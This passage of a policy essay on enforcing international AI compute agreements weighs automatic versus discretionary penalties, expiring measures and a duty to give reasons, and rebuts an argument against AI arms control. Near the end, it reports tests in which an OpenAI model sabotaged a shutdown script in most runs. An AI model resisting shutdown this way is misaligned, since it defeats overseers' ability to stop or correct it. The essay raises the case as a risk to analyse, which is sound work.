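Higher standards of proof also weaken deterrence. If A required two independent alarms before imposing a penalty, it would catch only 81 per cent of cheats instead of 90, given the error rates used earlier. Even if A always imposed the penalty after those alarms, the penalty needed to deter B would rise from about 0.11 to 0.23 times B's gain from cheating. But the chance of punishing an innocent country would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, which seems well worth the larger penalty.

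### When penalties are automatic

Errors in the finding do much more harm when the penalty is fixed. Suppose a single alarm counted as a finding, and an innocent country had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm every month. If the errors were independent, the country would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year, and honest governments would soon want to leave the agreement.

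A single penalty also couldn't both deter a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and be proportionate to a declaration that arrived a week late. The parties could agree on a scale of penalties, but one of them could then commit the most serious breach that still drew a lower penalty, and lawyers would argue over the boundaries between levels.

Automatic penalties also put pressure on whoever makes the finding. From 1985, American law made most aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year through 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Bush refused, and the aid stopped. Pakistan's nuclear programme had also advanced, so politics may not fully explain the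 change. But the law had given presidents a strong reason to overlook evidence of a device. Officials who want to avoid a fixed response can refuse to make the finding, as the IAEA Board may have done for South Korea.

Even when an automatic penalty takes effect, it may not last. In May 1998 India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions that the 1994 law required. The law was public before the tests, but it deterred neither government. (The two countries had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the tests did not breach it.) By July Congress had exempted credits for farm exports, which helped American wheat growers, and in October it let Clinton waive many of the other sanctions for a year. Roberts adds that the United States found little or no support abroad for economic penalties.

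Automatic consequences are more suitable when they are mild and the breach is easy to see. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as itself a procedural violation. If B locked out inspectors, the agreement would then require extra monitoring at B's other sites without anyone first having to decide whether B was hiding a training run.

### When governments choose

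Leaving the choice to governments avoids absurd penalties, but it can cause long delays. In the INF case, about six years passed between the first American concerns and the export restrictions. B would have a strong incentive to encourage such a delay by offering one more round of talks.

Governments that are free to choose their response can also protect their friends. If American officials found that a close ally had run an undeclared cluster, they might call it a technical matter, but call the same cluster in China a grave threat. The two cases might differ, as Iran's and South Korea's did in part. But if nobody has to explain the difference, outsiders will assume favouritism, and a rival will be less willing to accept the next finding.

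A government may also use a finding as a pretext for something it already wanted to do. Suppose A's leaders regret the agreement because their companies want to train larger models. A late declaration by B would give them a respectable reason to leave. Under a fixed scale of penalties, B would be penalized for declaring late, but A would still be bound by its limits.

Discretion has also succeeded. The United States withheld a strategic arms treaty until the Krasnoyarsk radar came down, though no rule required it to. American officials chose that response because they knew what Moscow wanted, which the drafters of the ABM Treaty could hardly have known in 1972.

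### Agreeing the consequences in advance

Daley suggests that the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. This prevents heavy penalties for small breaches. The parties also have to argue about fairness before they know who will break the rules, when each can imagine being either the accuser or the accused.

Such a list will never be complete. B may find a new way to evade the limit, or decide that a breach is worth the listed penalty. The list should therefore set minimum consequences and leave the parties free to agree on more.

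At the World Trade Organization, a finding of breach can lead to retaliation but doesn't require it. If a country loses a case and doesn't change its policy, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, and receives it unless every member objects, including the winner. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the trade harm that the winner has suffered. That limit may be too low to deter a breach. Downs and colleagues argue that the punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the breach helped it, which may be far more than the victim lost. For example, a secret training run by B might be enormously valuable to B but do A no measurable harm for months.

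The WTO system also shows how a powerful member can disable a body that makes findings. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear new cases. A losing country could then stall a dispute by filing an appeal that no one could hear. The drafters of a compute agreement should specify what happens if the body responsible for findings can't meet.

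### Measures that expire

A finding could also trigger mild measures at once, which would expire unless the parties renewed them. For example, it could start a 14-day supervised pause of B's suspect cluster, along with extra inspections. At the rental price used earlier, the pause would cost about $6.7 million. Without it, the cluster could perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, over ten times the MIRI limit for a single run. B would still have to cooperate in switching off the chips, but a refusal would be easy to see and could itself count as a breach.

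The expiry date protects an innocent B from a measure that continues only because nobody acts to end it. Much depends on who can renew the measure. B can end the pause by objecting if renewal requires everyone's consent, but A can keep it going indefinitely if it continues until everyone agrees to end it. Snapback was closer to the second arrangement, since inaction restored the sanctions.

When renewal must be unanimous, any member can block it, as the European Union has found. For years its economic sanctions on Russia came up for renewal every six months, and in January 2025 Hungary held out until it received assurances about its energy supplies. If B were guilty, a friend on the council could hold up renewal in the same way.

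A and B could ask a technical panel to decide whether to renew the measure, with one member from each side and a third whom both accept. The panel would judge only whether B had answered the inspectors' questions, and would leave sanctions to governments. If the two sides couldn't agree on the third member, the measure would still expire on time, and A would have gained two weeks to gather evidence. The extra time would be a modest benefit if B had already copied the model.

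### A duty to give reasons

The agreement could also require governments to explain their responses. A would say what the finding established, how sure it was, why it had chosen this response over milder ones, and what B could do to end it. Governments that chose to do nothing would have to give reasons too, which would make it harder to excuse an ally quietly.

Giving reasons wouldn't stop a determined government from lying, and some explanations would expose intelligence sources unless a trusted panel reviewed them in private. But a published explanation can be useful later. If A said it was suspending its own limits only until B registered a cluster, keeping them suspended after B had done so would make A look dishonest. Other countries could also compare A's reasons across cases.

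An explanation takes time to write, so a duty to publish one before every response would help a party that cheats quickly. For pauses and inspections, A could act first and explain within a few days. For sanctions or force, where a mistake would do far more harm, A should usually have to explain first.

### If only one side obeys

All these designs assume that an agreement would restrain both sides. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while the United States complied. In their view, Beijing favours AI arms control because it knows that domestic law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in AI, so it would benefit from slowing the leader. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny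 China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing.

An American company that hid a training run would risk prosecution, leaks and hostile reporters, while a Chinese company that hid one on its government's orders would probably have much less to fear at home. A secret American programme would probably also be easier for outsiders to discover.

But a country can obey the law without keeping a limit that its rival is breaking. The United States exceeded the SALT II limits in 1986 and left the INF Treaty in 2019, both times after accusing Moscow of violations. A treaty could let A suspend its limits quickly after a serious breach. A would still be exposed between the start of B's cheating and A's response, and if B's cluster were fast enough, that interval could be decisive.

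The historical cases in the article are also better evidence about weak enforcement than about treaties as such. Dodge and Hochberg write that the victors of the First World War knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to respond. In June 1935, three months after Hitler openly rejected the treaty's limits on the German army, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 per cent of the size of the British navy. By Iklé's reasoning, a government that expects its violations to be tolerated has little reason to comply. Nobody knows how Germany would have behaved if it had expected a severe response.

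Dodge and Hochberg would reply that verification is close to impossible anyway, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, which they then edited.) This is a good argument against inspecting every use of a model but a weaker one against counting chips, and their own policy of denial depends on knowing where the chips are. They report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a review of public tenders that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Poor tracking would weaken both a treaty and an embargo, although an embargo can still work despite some leaks because it only has to slow China down.

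They say that the West and its allies control these supplies for now, and cite estimates that the advantage might last five to ten years. During that time, selling China chips on condition that it kept the agreement would give a finding of breach more force, but it would also supply a rival with computing power before anyone knew whether it would comply. Dodge and Hochberg would surely reject that arrangement.

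Denial also does little to reduce the risk that an American company loses control of its own AI. The article itself describes tests by Palisade Research in which an older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown. If such behaviour became dangerous in a much more capable system, an American lead over China wouldn't help.

Finkelstein (1962) asked in *Arms inspection* whether having no agreement would be worse than having one with imperfect checks. For AI, the answer depends partly on what the complying side gives up. Under a strict ban, an honest A might fall behind a cheating B before discovering the breach. If A and B had promised only to declare their large training runs, A would have revealed some of its plans to a dishonest rival but could have kept training.
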